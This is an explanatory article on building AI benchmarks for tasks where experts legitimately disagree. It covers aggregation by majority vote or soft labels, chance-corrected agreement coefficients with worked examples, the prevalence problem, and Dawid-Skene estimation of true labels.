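# Benchmarks for tasks without a single correct answer, and how to model disagreement among expert annotators

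## Why experts disagree and what a benchmark assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with answers attached, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Each task, such as a sentence to classify or a scan to read, is called an item, and the answers usually come from people. An annotator is anyone who labels or rates an item; an expert annotator has professional training in the task. Most benchmarks give each item one correct answer, but in much professional work, competent experts answer the same item differently. Two dermatologists may name different diseases, or one financial analyst may read a sentence as good news while another finds no news in it. Research on annotator disagreement covers how to measure it, how to tell a mistake from a reasonable difference of view, and what to do with the disagreement when training or scoring a model.

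### How several opinions become one label

Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013), in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, followed the usual procedure to build a dataset from news articles about companies listed in Helsinki. They chose about 5,000 sentences and recruited 16 people with a background in finance, most of them master's students. Five to eight annotators marked each sentence positive, negative or neutral from an investor's point of view. The label with the most votes became the gold label, the single answer that a dataset treats as correct. One label won more than half the votes in 4,840 sentences, and the annotators were unanimous on 2,259 of these, or 47%. Malo and colleagues also published smaller sets with stronger agreement, but the full set doesn't show whether a "positive" label was unanimous or won narrowly.

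Some teams use adjudication instead, in which a senior annotator or a discussion settles disagreements. The annotators of *SEntFiN 1.0* (2023), a dataset of financial headlines, first worked alone and then went through a consensus stage that set the final label. Teams also need a rule for ties. *SubjECTive-QA* (Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues, 2024) covers earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss results and take questions from analysts. Three annotators rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on features such as optimism and clarity. If all three differed, the answer got a 1. That happened in 5.88% of cases, and in another 45.18% one annotator disagreed with the other two. The final ratings therefore don't show the disagreement that occurred in about half of cases.

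Developers then train a model to reproduce the gold labels on one part of the data and test it on the rest. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items where the model's answer matches the gold label.

Using a majority vote as the answer key assumes that each item has one correct answer and that an annotator who gives another has made an error. This is often a fair assumption. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts it for questions like whether an image contains a bird, but doubts it for whether a comment is toxic. The assumption also justifies the vote. If annotators make errors independently, and each is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one, the most common answer becomes more likely to be correct as the panel grows. But if they disagree because they hold different standards, a bigger panel only gives a more precise estimate of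 which standard is more popular.

Information can be lost even before annotators' votes are counted. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a well-known mushroom dataset whose labels come from a field guide. Its creator put species of "unknown edibility" in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones. This is sensible for foraging but works less well as an answer key, because a model that correctly identifies a species as having unknown edibility can't be marked correct.

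### The item, the task and the annotator

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, groups the causes of disagreement under the data, the task and the annotator.

Experts can disagree because of the item itself, and dermatology offers a clear example. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained several image-recognition networks on photographs of skin lesions and picked out 190 images that the networks consistently got wrong. They mixed these with 80 that every network got right and showed all 270 to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience. Agreement among the six was 0.456 on the easy images and 0.275 on the hard ones, measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors and the question were the same in both groups, so the difference must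 lie in the pictures. Poor image quality explains some of it, since 18 of the 270 were too blurred or poor to diagnose comfortably. The dermatologists' agreement with the dataset's own labels fell much further, from 0.61 to 0.08, but that drop is harder to interpret because wrong labels would also produce it, though they would not make the doctors disagree with one another.

In procurement, expert annotators kept disagreeing because of how the task was designed. They had to sort sentences from commercial documents by the reason each gives to buy, and the task was a forced choice, with exactly one option allowed per sentence: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand, obligation and safety, or no reason at all. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, replaced the single choice with nine yes/no questions, three for each kind of reason. Nearly half of the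 sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. Under a forced choice, two annotators may understand a sentence promising a safer machine that is also cheaper to run identically, but choose different categories and be recorded as disagreeing.

Disagreement also comes from the annotators themselves. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists shared a detailed scoring guide and had practised together for 90 minutes, but their reliability was poor on all eight factors. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the replies rather than the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40. Reliability was lowest on whether a reply respected the limits of what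 an AI should do. On that factor, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

Interviews showed that this pattern came from different standards, not carelessness. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only when the chatbot told the user outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which is neither psychiatrist's opinion. With three raters, the study cannot show how common each view is among psychiatrists, but it does show that trained people can hold either.

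The causes of disagreement also overlap. Xu and Jurgens point out that the same text can be clear under one set of categories and ambiguous under another. If the psychiatrists' scoring guide had specified whether a reply needs an explicit disclaimer, they would probably have agreed more, but only because whoever wrote the guide had settled the question for them.

### What would settle the disagreement

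When deciding how to handle a disagreement among experts, it helps to ask what, if anything, would lead them to agree, because knowing the cause of the disagreement is not quite enough.

Experts sometimes disagree because a correct answer exists but they lack the evidence to determine it. A lesion is either malignant or not, for example, but a photograph may not show which. The spread of diagnoses then reflects the panel's uncertainty, and a biopsy might prove the minority right. Even a biopsy may not settle the question. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that examining tissue under a microscope, dermatology's usual reference standard, produces only moderate agreement.

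When a question is ambiguous, experts answer different questions without knowing it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of "Berlin decided", where an annotator might tag Berlin as a place or as an organisation (the government). One line in the instructions saying which tag to use fixes this. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) distinguishes such gaps in the guidelines from ambiguity in the text itself, which clearer instructions cannot remove.

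Questions that look equivalent can produce substantially different labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple rules such as a dress code and a school meal policy. One group of annotators said whether an item had the features that the rule forbids, such as a high sugar content. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Logically, the answers should match. With 20 people per item in each group, the share finding a violation differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and online comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets. The answers about features usually implied more violations. The annotators were crowd workers, so the gap may be a different size among professionals. But a dataset builder who asks experts for facts and then applies the rule mechanically still risks getting labels that differ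 from the experts' own judgments about whether the rule was broken.

Experts differ in their standards when they have the same evidence and understand the question the same way but weigh things differently, as the psychiatrists do. More data would not resolve their disagreement. A hospital or an AI company can adopt one standard, and often has to, but that is a policy decision, and the gold label will not show that.

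A vote count doesn't show why experts disagree. Three dissenters on a panel of ten might lack evidence, have misread the instructions, or belong to another school of thought.

### From noise to "human label variation"

For a long time, researchers explained all disagreement among annotators as noise. The classic statistical treatment, the Dawid-Skene model of 1979, infers a hidden true label for each item along with each annotator's error rates. Because the model assumes one true label per item, it treats disagreement as annotator error even when an item has two good answers.

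Aroyo and Welty argued against that view in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They asked annotators which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence says that gadolinium agents, used for patients with severe kidney failure, "show signs of" a fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings are reasonable. In one task, medical experts agreed with each other on only 30% of sentences. Experts also tended to mark relations they knew to be true, even when the sentence didn't state them.

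Aroyo and Welty listed seven "myths" of annotation, including the beliefs that disagreement is bad, that experts are better, and that detailed guidelines help. They argue that precise guidelines can raise agreement without raising quality. They cite one rulebook that told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Annotators following that rule can all agree on a bad label, because it counts a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to get away from the chaos in the capital as evidence that she was located in the capital.

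They instead showed each sentence to many people and recorded how many gave each answer. When the answers were spread out, the cause might be a vague sentence, overlapping categories or a poor worker. These three causes match the corners of an older diagram of meaning, the triangle of sign, referent and interpreter, and again correspond to the item, the task and the annotator.

They went further and claimed that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative". Their argument does not depend on this claim, and the skin lesions count against it, since whether a lesion is a melanoma does not depend on how many experts label it one. The more modest claim, that a spread of labels carries information, is the one that lasted.

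In 2022, Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators' labels that do not come from mistakes such as lapses of attention. Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be valid. The paper divides researchers into those who resolve variation, by voting or discarding contested items, and those who embrace it and train on all the labels. Plank also acknowledges that separating error from signal is an open problem, which matters a great deal because the definition depends on being able to do so.

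Annotation practice has changed less than the terms used to describe it. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that the idea of a single truth still prevails. Better-qualified annotators do not guarantee a single correct answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) revisits three sets of expert annotations and reports that new human coders disagreed with the original experts no more than with one another.

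### Ten analysts and one sentence

Suppose a chief executive says on an earnings call, "Margins should hold up better than we feared in the spring, though orders in Europe remain soft." Ten analysts label the tone. Six say positive, three say neutral and one says negative.

A soft label records the share of votes for each answer as a probability distribution, here 0.6 positive, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 negative. A majority vote keeps only "positive", and the label would be the same if all ten analysts had said positive, or if six had said positive and four negative. An investor would want to know about the six-to-four split, because it means the analysts interpreted the same news in opposite ways. The actual disagreement in this example is milder and probably more typical. In the study by Malo and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 98.7% of the time when separating positive from negative,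 but only 75.2% when separating positive from neutral, where they had to tell real good news from "company glitter".

The result of the vote also depends on which analysts are asked. Most datasets would use fewer than ten. If three of the ten are drawn at random, there are 120 possible panels. In 80, at least two members say positive; in 22, at least two say neutral; in the other 18, all three differ. If three-way splits go to the middle value, as in *SubjECTive-QA*, then 40 of the 120 panels, or one in three, give the same sentence the gold label "neutral" instead of "positive".

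If "positive" is the only correct answer, a model that puts 60% of its probability on positive gets the same full marks as one that puts 99% there. A model that answers "neutral", as three of the ten analysts did, gets the same zero as one that answers "negative". *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of accuracy penalises honest uncertainty, and that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is itself the correct target. But if the one analyst who answered "negative" misheard the sentence, the 0.1 for negative in that distribution reflects a mistake rather than a legitimate disagreement.

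### Work that no program can check

Expert disagreement doesn't matter much when software can check the answer, by running code against tests or verifying a proof. No such check exists for a credit memo, a reply to a suicidal user or a plan for a research project, so expert opinion is the only way to judge them. In *TASTE*, a benchmark of research proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) accept that human judgment has to serve as ground truth for such work even though humans often disagree.

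That changes what a score means. An analyst picked at random from the ten matches the gold label six times in ten. On a benchmark made of sentences like that one, a model with 90% accuracy predicts the majority of analysts better than one analyst does. The score doesn't show that the model reads earnings calls better than analysts do, which is a different and possibly more useful skill. The problem also affects training, because developers use human ratings to teach models how to behave. A model trained on the psychiatrists' averages would learn to match the 3 that neither of them meant.

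Högberg and colleagues add that it is difficult to use human labels to judge systems meant to surpass humans. If five of six dermatologists miss a melanoma, the gold label by majority vote is "no melanoma", and a model that detects it is marked wrong.

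## Measuring how much annotators disagree

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is percent agreement, the share of items to which they give the same label. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information. They agree that 20 are statements and 50 are requests, so their percent agreement is 70%.

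Annotators sometimes agree by chance, and how often they do so differs from task to task. Two annotators who pick labels uniformly at random agree half the time when there are two labels and a third of the time when there are three. Chance agreement is also higher when one label is very common, because two annotators who nearly always choose it will usually agree even if they don't read the items. Percent agreement therefore can't be compared across tasks.

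### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected coefficients subtract the agreement that the annotators' overall label frequencies would produce by luck:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ the agreement expected by chance. The result is negative when annotators agree less often than chance predicts.

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. In the dialogue example, one annotator used "statement" for 30% of utterances and the other for 40%. By chance, both would choose "statement" 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time and "request" 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, so Aₑ is 0.54 and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35. An older coefficient, Scott's pi, estimates chance agreement from the two annotators' pooled labels and gives 0.34.

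The gap between the two is usually that small, but they measure different things. Artstein and Poesio compare an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst with two neutral ones. The first pair will agree less often, so their advice is harder to reproduce with other analysts, and pi measures that reproducibility. When the optimist and the pessimist do agree, though, their advice deserves more trust, and Cohen's kappa partly reflects this. Artstein and Poesio recommend a pooled coefficient such as pi for judging whether a dataset's labels are reproducible.

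Fleiss' kappa extends the pooled version to larger panels. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree:

Aᵢ = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of annotators and nₖ the number who chose label k. For the ten analysts who split six positive, three neutral and one negative, agreement is (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 0.40. Suppose all ten label a second sentence positive (1.00) and split nine to one between negative and neutral on a third (0.80). Mean agreement over the three sentences is then 0.733. Of the 30 labels, 16 are positive, 4 neutral and 10 negative, and the squares of those shares add up to an expected agreement of 0.413. Fleiss' kappa is (0.733 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or 0.55.

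### Ordered labels, missing ratings and numerical scores

Fleiss' kappa counts a positive-negative split as no worse than a positive-neutral one, and it needs the same number of labels for every item. Krippendorff's alpha has neither restriction. It is built from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two labels that annotators gave to the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses the distance function. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't, which makes alpha almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. Alpha for the three sentences is 0.56.

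For numerical labels, the usual distance is the squared difference. If negative is −1, neutral 0 and positive 1, neighbouring labels are at distance 1 and opposite ones at distance 4, and alpha for the same three sentences rises from 0.56 to 0.77. Krippendorff's distance for ranked labels avoids assuming that the steps are equal. It counts how many of the dataset's labels lie between the two ranks, adds half of those at each end, and squares the total, which gives an alpha of 0.76. Alpha rises even though the answers are the same, because the analysts mostly disagreed about neighbouring labels. A published alpha therefore means little without its distance function. Weighted kappa gives similar partial credit when there are only two annotators.

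Alpha also works when ratings are missing, because it uses whatever pairs of labels exist. If only seven of the ten analysts label a sentence, alpha uses their 21 pairs, weighted so that every label has equal influence. A sentence with only one label is excluded because there is no other label to compare it with.

For scores on a numerical scale, many researchers use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In a common version it is a ratio of variances:

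ICC = items / (items + annotators + residual)

Variation in scores can be split into true differences between items, differences in how strict annotators are, and a residual that covers everything else. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists six versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), so reporting only "ICC" doesn't identify which one was used. Some versions ignore consistent differences in strictness. If one grader always gives exactly two points less than another, these versions show perfect reliability, while a version that measures absolute agreement does not.

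Other versions of the ICC describe the average of k annotators instead of a single annotator, and divide the annotator and residual terms by k. If items account for half the variance, the ICC is 0.50 for one annotator and 0.80 for the mean of four. For one set of grades, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade, which most content analysts would reject, and an ICC of 0.802 for panel means, which counts as good. The ICC for panel means is the relevant figure if only the averages matter. But an average can be stable and still be a score that no annotator would give, as with the psychiatrists' 3.

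The choice among these coefficients follows mostly from the data, as James sets out:

| Coefficient | Type of label | Annotators | Allows missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | Two | No |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | Two | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories | Three or more, same number per item | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any, with a suitable distance | Two or more | Yes |
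| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more | Yes |

All the kappas in the table assume that an annotator gives an item only one label. *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends Fleiss' kappa to tasks where an annotator may choose several categories for the same item.

### When almost everything gets the same label

Two auditors check 100 filings and agree on 90 of them, marking 45 as compliant and 45 as non-compliant. Of the other ten, each auditor marks a different five as compliant. Each auditor therefore uses each label 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

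Now suppose all 90 agreements are "compliant" and the disagreements again split five each way. Each auditor calls 95 filings compliant. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly higher than the auditors' actual agreement of 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

This is the prevalence problem, and it turns up regularly in real data. In an extreme case, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of how well summaries were written, although the raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners judged whether 60 animal eyes passed for breeding and agreed on 53, of which 52 were passes and one was a failure. Kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the split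 of agreements to 27 and 26 and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

One response is to estimate chance agreement differently, as Gwet's AC1 does. For two labels, it sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one label, so chance agreement falls as the labels become less balanced. For the auditors who agree only on compliant filings, chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89, compared with 0.80 in the balanced case.

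Artstein and Poesio instead defend the low kappa. If one label is very common, annotators can agree often without being able to tell the labels apart, so the real test is whether they agree on the rare one. They show that when the rare label and disagreements are both scarce, kappa is roughly the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other also assigned. The auditors flagged ten filings between them and agreed on none. That should worry a client who hired them to find violations, but it would not be apparent from an AC1 of 0.89.

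*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* includes a less extreme case, a yes/no question that annotators answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, which implies that when one annotator said yes, a second agreed slightly less than half the time.

A low kappa on lopsided data still doesn't prove that the annotators are bad. If nearly all of the legal summaries were well written, the raters had little chance to show that they could recognise a poor one. Only a sample with more poor summaries could test that. Where such a sample isn't available, it helps to report agreement separately for each label. In the lopsided case, 180 of the auditors' 190 "compliant" labels matched the other auditor's label, but none of their ten "non-compliant" labels did.

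### Disagreement on a single item

The easiest measure of disagreement on a single item is the share of annotator pairs that disagree, which is 1 minus the Aᵢ in Fleiss' kappa. The ten analysts form 45 pairs, 27 of which disagree, so the share is 0.60. Unlike a dataset-wide coefficient, this measure shows which items the annotators disagreed on.

The other common measure is entropy, which is higher the more evenly the labels are spread:

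H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Disagreement can be measured by the entropy of the labels, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k. Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 = 1.295 bits. Entropy is 0 when all annotators choose the same label, and an even three-way split gives 1.58 bits, the maximum for three labels.

Neither measure depends on what the labels mean. If six analysts said positive and four negative, entropy would fall to 0.97 bits and the share of differing pairs to 0.53, even though this split should worry an investor more. The average squared difference between the two labels in a pair, with the labels again numbered −1, 0 and 1, correctly rises from 1.0 for the original split to 2.1 for this one.

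Entropy also comes out too low when there are few annotators. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) puts the error at about one bit for three annotators when an item has five to ten plausible labels. Of the 120 possible panels of three drawn from the ten analysts, 21 are unanimous and would record no disagreement. The average entropy over all 120 panels is 0.86 bits, compared with 1.30 for the full ten analysts. The share of differing pairs has no such bias, and its average over the same panels is exactly 0.60, the same as for all ten. This makes it the safer measure when each item has only three annotators, as is common, though any single panel can still be far off.

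### What a low coefficient leaves open

An agreement coefficient doesn't show why annotators disagreed. Carelessness, vague instructions and different standards can all produce the same kappa, because kappa is calculated only from the labels.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people independently scored 168 images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.350. Their average scores ranged from 0.82 to 1.26, so at least some of the disagreement came from differences in strictness, which could not have been seen from kappa alone. Artstein warns in a handbook chapter that a single overall coefficient can hide differences between items and between annotators, and suggests using agreement to explore the data as well as to accept or reject it. Finding the cause of a disagreement takes further evidence, such as asking the same people again or collecting their reasons.

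High agreement can also be misleading. James notes that tight deadlines may raise agreement by pushing annotators towards superficial judgments. Krippendorff's rules, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, require annotators to follow written instructions and work independently of each other. Experts who have collaborated for years may agree because they share unwritten assumptions, in which case outsiders following the same instructions would not reproduce their labels. This is a concern for expert benchmarks because projects can often recruit only a small group of colleagues.

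### Where the thresholds came from

Papers often describe agreement between annotators as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 divided kappa into bands of 0.2, calling 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and 0.6 to 0.8 substantial. They chose the boundaries based on personal opinion and offered no evidence for them.

Language researchers mostly use a stricter rule. In 1996, Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* urged them to adopt kappa from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in social science. Krippendorff's rule, which came with it, treats values above 0.8 as good and allows tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff had proposed the 0.67 very cautiously and later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers, by contrast, are satisfied with anything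 above 0.4.

A fixed cutoff can also be harder to reach on tasks with fewer labels. If two annotators each find the right label 85% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong one at random, and all labels are equally common, their kappa is 0.49 with two labels and 0.69 with ten. The choice of coefficient can also affect whether a set of labels meets the cutoff. Artstein and Poesio constructed a set with a pi of 0.7995 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.8013, on either side of the well-known 0.8 cutoff, although they admit that this took a lot of experimenting.

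Some researchers would therefore let the standard depend on the purpose. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for research in schools, treats a kappa near 0.4 as more acceptable where the underlying truth is uncertain. James cites a proposal to replace universal cutoffs with replication, so that researchers judge a result against the agreement others get when they repeat the same task.

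The more serious objection is that a required threshold gives dataset builders a reason to drop hard items. Fleiss' kappa for the analysts' three sentences was 0.55. Removing the sentence that split them six to three to one raises it to 0.82, and the dataset passes the threshold. The remaining items are easier for people and probably for models too, so a benchmark built this way would overstate how well a model handles the full range of cases.

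*Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes earlier studies of reflective writing that kept only the sentences on which most annotators agreed. In one of them, kappa between pairs of annotators was initially 0.10 to 0.51. It rose to 0.35 to 0.67 after the researchers removed sentences without a majority and settled some remaining disagreements by discussion. In the 2026 study, alpha across all texts was 0.68 for the indicator with the lowest agreement. Including every text tends to lower the score, but the result describes the whole task.

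Defenders of thresholds reasonably reply that low agreement is often the first sign of a badly defined task. The procurement experts, for example, disagreed because they had to choose one reason per sentence. Low agreement can still be a problem even if a model can learn from the labels. In simulations by Reidsma and Carletta, models learned well from unreliable labels as long as the disagreements were random, but badly from more reliable labels whose disagreements followed a pattern. Artstein and Poesio discuss these results and accept that agreement is a poor guide to how well a model will learn, but they argue that researchers still need evidence that what it learned is meaningful.

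Both sides have a point, and they are compatible if dataset builders respond to a low coefficient by examining the instructions rather than deleting items. If annotators still disagree after the instructions are revised, the builders can keep the contested items and publish the individual labels along with the coefficient for the full set.

### Does human agreement limit a system's score?

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the highest score a system can reach, but Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, found 20 systems, in six papers, that had exceeded it. The limit is intuitive, because if two experts match each other only 70% of the time, it seems odd to expect a machine to match either of them more often. Boguslav and Cohen also used a professional search service to look for the origin of the claim, and found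 prominent papers that assert it but none that cites a source.

Two of the ten analysts, drawn at random, agree on the sentence 40% of the time. A system that always answers "positive" matches a randomly drawn analyst 60% of the time, because it never gives a minority answer. No other answer does better, so 60% is the true limit on accuracy. Inoshita gives the general rule that the best possible accuracy against one random annotator on an item is the share of annotators who chose the most common label. For a dataset, it is the average of those shares. With a large pool of experts, the rate at which two of them agree on an item equals this limit only if the pool is unanimous or splits evenly among the labels it uses. Otherwise the agreement rate is lower, and a system can exceed it.

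Disagreement between experts therefore limits a system's score against one expert's labels, but the limit is usually higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other. Still, on 100 sentences as divisive as this one, a perfect system would average only 60 correct answers and almost never reach 80. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the same limit applies to people and machines, and concludes that a test made of such items may be unable to distinguish an expert from a novice.

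A system can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, depending on what it can learn. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who applied the same rule with some randomness. They trained a simple model on 1,000 of the annotators' labels and tested it on 100 new items. The model's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16. The model's advantage grew when the annotators had different thresholds, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The advantage shrank when the annotators used information that the model lacked, and it disappeared in some runs where that information was important. Real systems often lack such information, which may explain why agreement between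 annotators seemed for so long to be a ceiling on model performance.

The limit also depends on the answer key. A system that answers "positive" gets full marks on the analysts' sentence if it is scored against the majority label. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, an automatic judge had a weighted kappa of 0.53 to 0.58 with each of the four people, close to the human average of 0.53. Its kappa with their majority label was 0.729, higher than that of any pair of humans. That comparison favors the judge because a majority label is less noisy than one person's. The judge leads by less in a fairer comparison, where its ratings have a correlation of 0.698 with the average of all four people, and each person's ratings have a correlation of 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three.

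*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) similarly estimates an upper limit from how well individual human responses match the combined human answer, but notes that models may exceed it. The estimate is better understood as a measure of typical human performance.

If a correct answer exists independently of the panel, such as a biopsy result, the experts' agreement limits their own average accuracy but not the system's. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that if annotators tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average pairwise agreement, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. For a large panel whose pairs agree 64% of the time, average accuracy is at most about 80%.

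Estimating the limit for a real dataset is difficult because small panels make experts appear to agree more than they do. Across the 120 possible panels of three analysts, the most common answer's share averages 0.675, compared with 0.60 for the full group. Inoshita examined GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments with an average of between three and four annotators per comment. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. A public classifier had an error of 39%, so it could have been well short of the limit or already at it. The only firm conclusion was that at least about a third of its errors were unavoidable.

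## Telling mistakes from legitimate differences

Human label variation, as Plank defines it, excludes mistakes, but vote counts don't show which labels are mistakes. Researchers have therefore tried estimating each annotator's error rate, having the same person label an item twice, asking annotators to explain their labels, and dividing the variation in a large set of labels among its possible sources.

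### Estimating a hidden true label

To infer its hidden true labels, the Dawid-Skene model needs only the annotators' labels and a record of who gave each one. It describes each annotator with a table of error rates, in which θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that annotator j answers l when the true label is k. An analyst who often takes neutral sentences for positive ones would have a high θ(neutral, positive). If πₖ is the share of all items whose true label is k, the probability that item i has true label k is proportional to

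πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is annotator j's answer and Π means multiplying over everyone who labelled the item.

Both the true labels and the annotators' error rates are unknown at the start. Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating one and estimating the other. It begins with a rough guess, such as the vote shares. One step calculates how probable each true label is for every item. The other treats those probabilities as correct and recalculates how often each annotator gives each answer to items of each true class. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing appreciably. The output is a probability for each label on each item and a table of error rates for each annotator.

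The model can favor a minority answer if it comes from a sufficiently more accurate annotator. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time on yes/no items and two others are each right 70% of the time. If the other two disagree with the first, the model assigns a 78% probability to the first annotator's answer. It can also correct for a consistent bias, such as an analyst's habit of reading neutral sentences as positive.

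Estimating the error rates takes a lot of data, because a task with five labels has 20 rates per annotator. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) describes simpler versions of the model. One assumes that an annotator's wrong answers fall evenly on all the wrong labels, and another gives everyone the same error rates. A third version pulls each annotator's rates towards the group's, which generally improves predictions.

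The model's main weakness is that it can strongly favor one answer even when an item has no single right answer. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and each of ten annotators is assumed to be 80% accurate, each "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each "no" divides them by 4. If six say yes and four say no, the odds are 4⁶/4⁴ = 16 to 1, so the model gives yes a 94% probability. Only the two-vote margin matters, so a panel of 100 that split 51 to 49 would give the same probability.

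Now suppose the item is truly contested, and half of all qualified people would say yes. About three in four random panels of ten would split 6 to 4 or more unevenly. For each of those panels, the model would assign at least 94% probability to one answer, which would be yes as often as no.

This overconfidence shrinks when contested items are common, because frequent disagreement lowers the annotators' estimated accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the same 6 to 4 split gives only 69% certainty. The overconfidence is greatest when a few contested items sit among many easy ones, which keep the accuracy estimates high. A dataset builder can look for this by counting close votes. If ten annotators were each 80% accurate and made independent errors, they would split 6 to 4 or 5 to 5 on about 12% of items. A much higher share would mean these assumptions are wrong.

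The model also assumes that annotators make errors independently. If six of the ten learned the same wrong rule, it counts their agreement as six separate pieces of evidence.

Some of the extensions that Xu and Jurgens survey add a difficulty level for each item, so that a split can be attributed to the item as well as the annotators, but they still produce one answer. Another, NUTMEG, infers a separate label for each demographic group. It allows for real differences only along lines that the researcher has recorded, and schools of thought among financial analysts are unlikely to follow age or gender. Pullin and colleagues say they want to estimate the true class only "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined", but the model has no output to indicate when it isn't.

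### Asking the same person twice

An annotator who sees an item again should repeat a considered view but probably won't repeat a lapse of attention. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues tested whether annotators repeat their answers in *Consistency is Key* (2025), and found that they answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. The annotators judged whether a message was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to something. Each task had 50 items, all of which earlier annotators had disagreed on.

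Thirty crowd workers began the study, and 16 completed both rounds, which were two weeks apart. Their second answers matched their first 74.2% of the time. Self-agreement was no higher than 80.5% on any task, and the most consistent worker reached 81.5%.

On a yes/no question, someone who gives their usual answer 85% of the time and departs from it at random will match their own earlier answer just under 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), so a self-agreement rate of about 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels were wrong.

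Two different annotators disagreed on 33.3% of labels, only 7.5 points more than the 25.8% on which annotators disagreed with themselves. Stable differences between people therefore account for less than a quarter of the disagreement on these items, and the rest looks like inconsistency within individual annotators.

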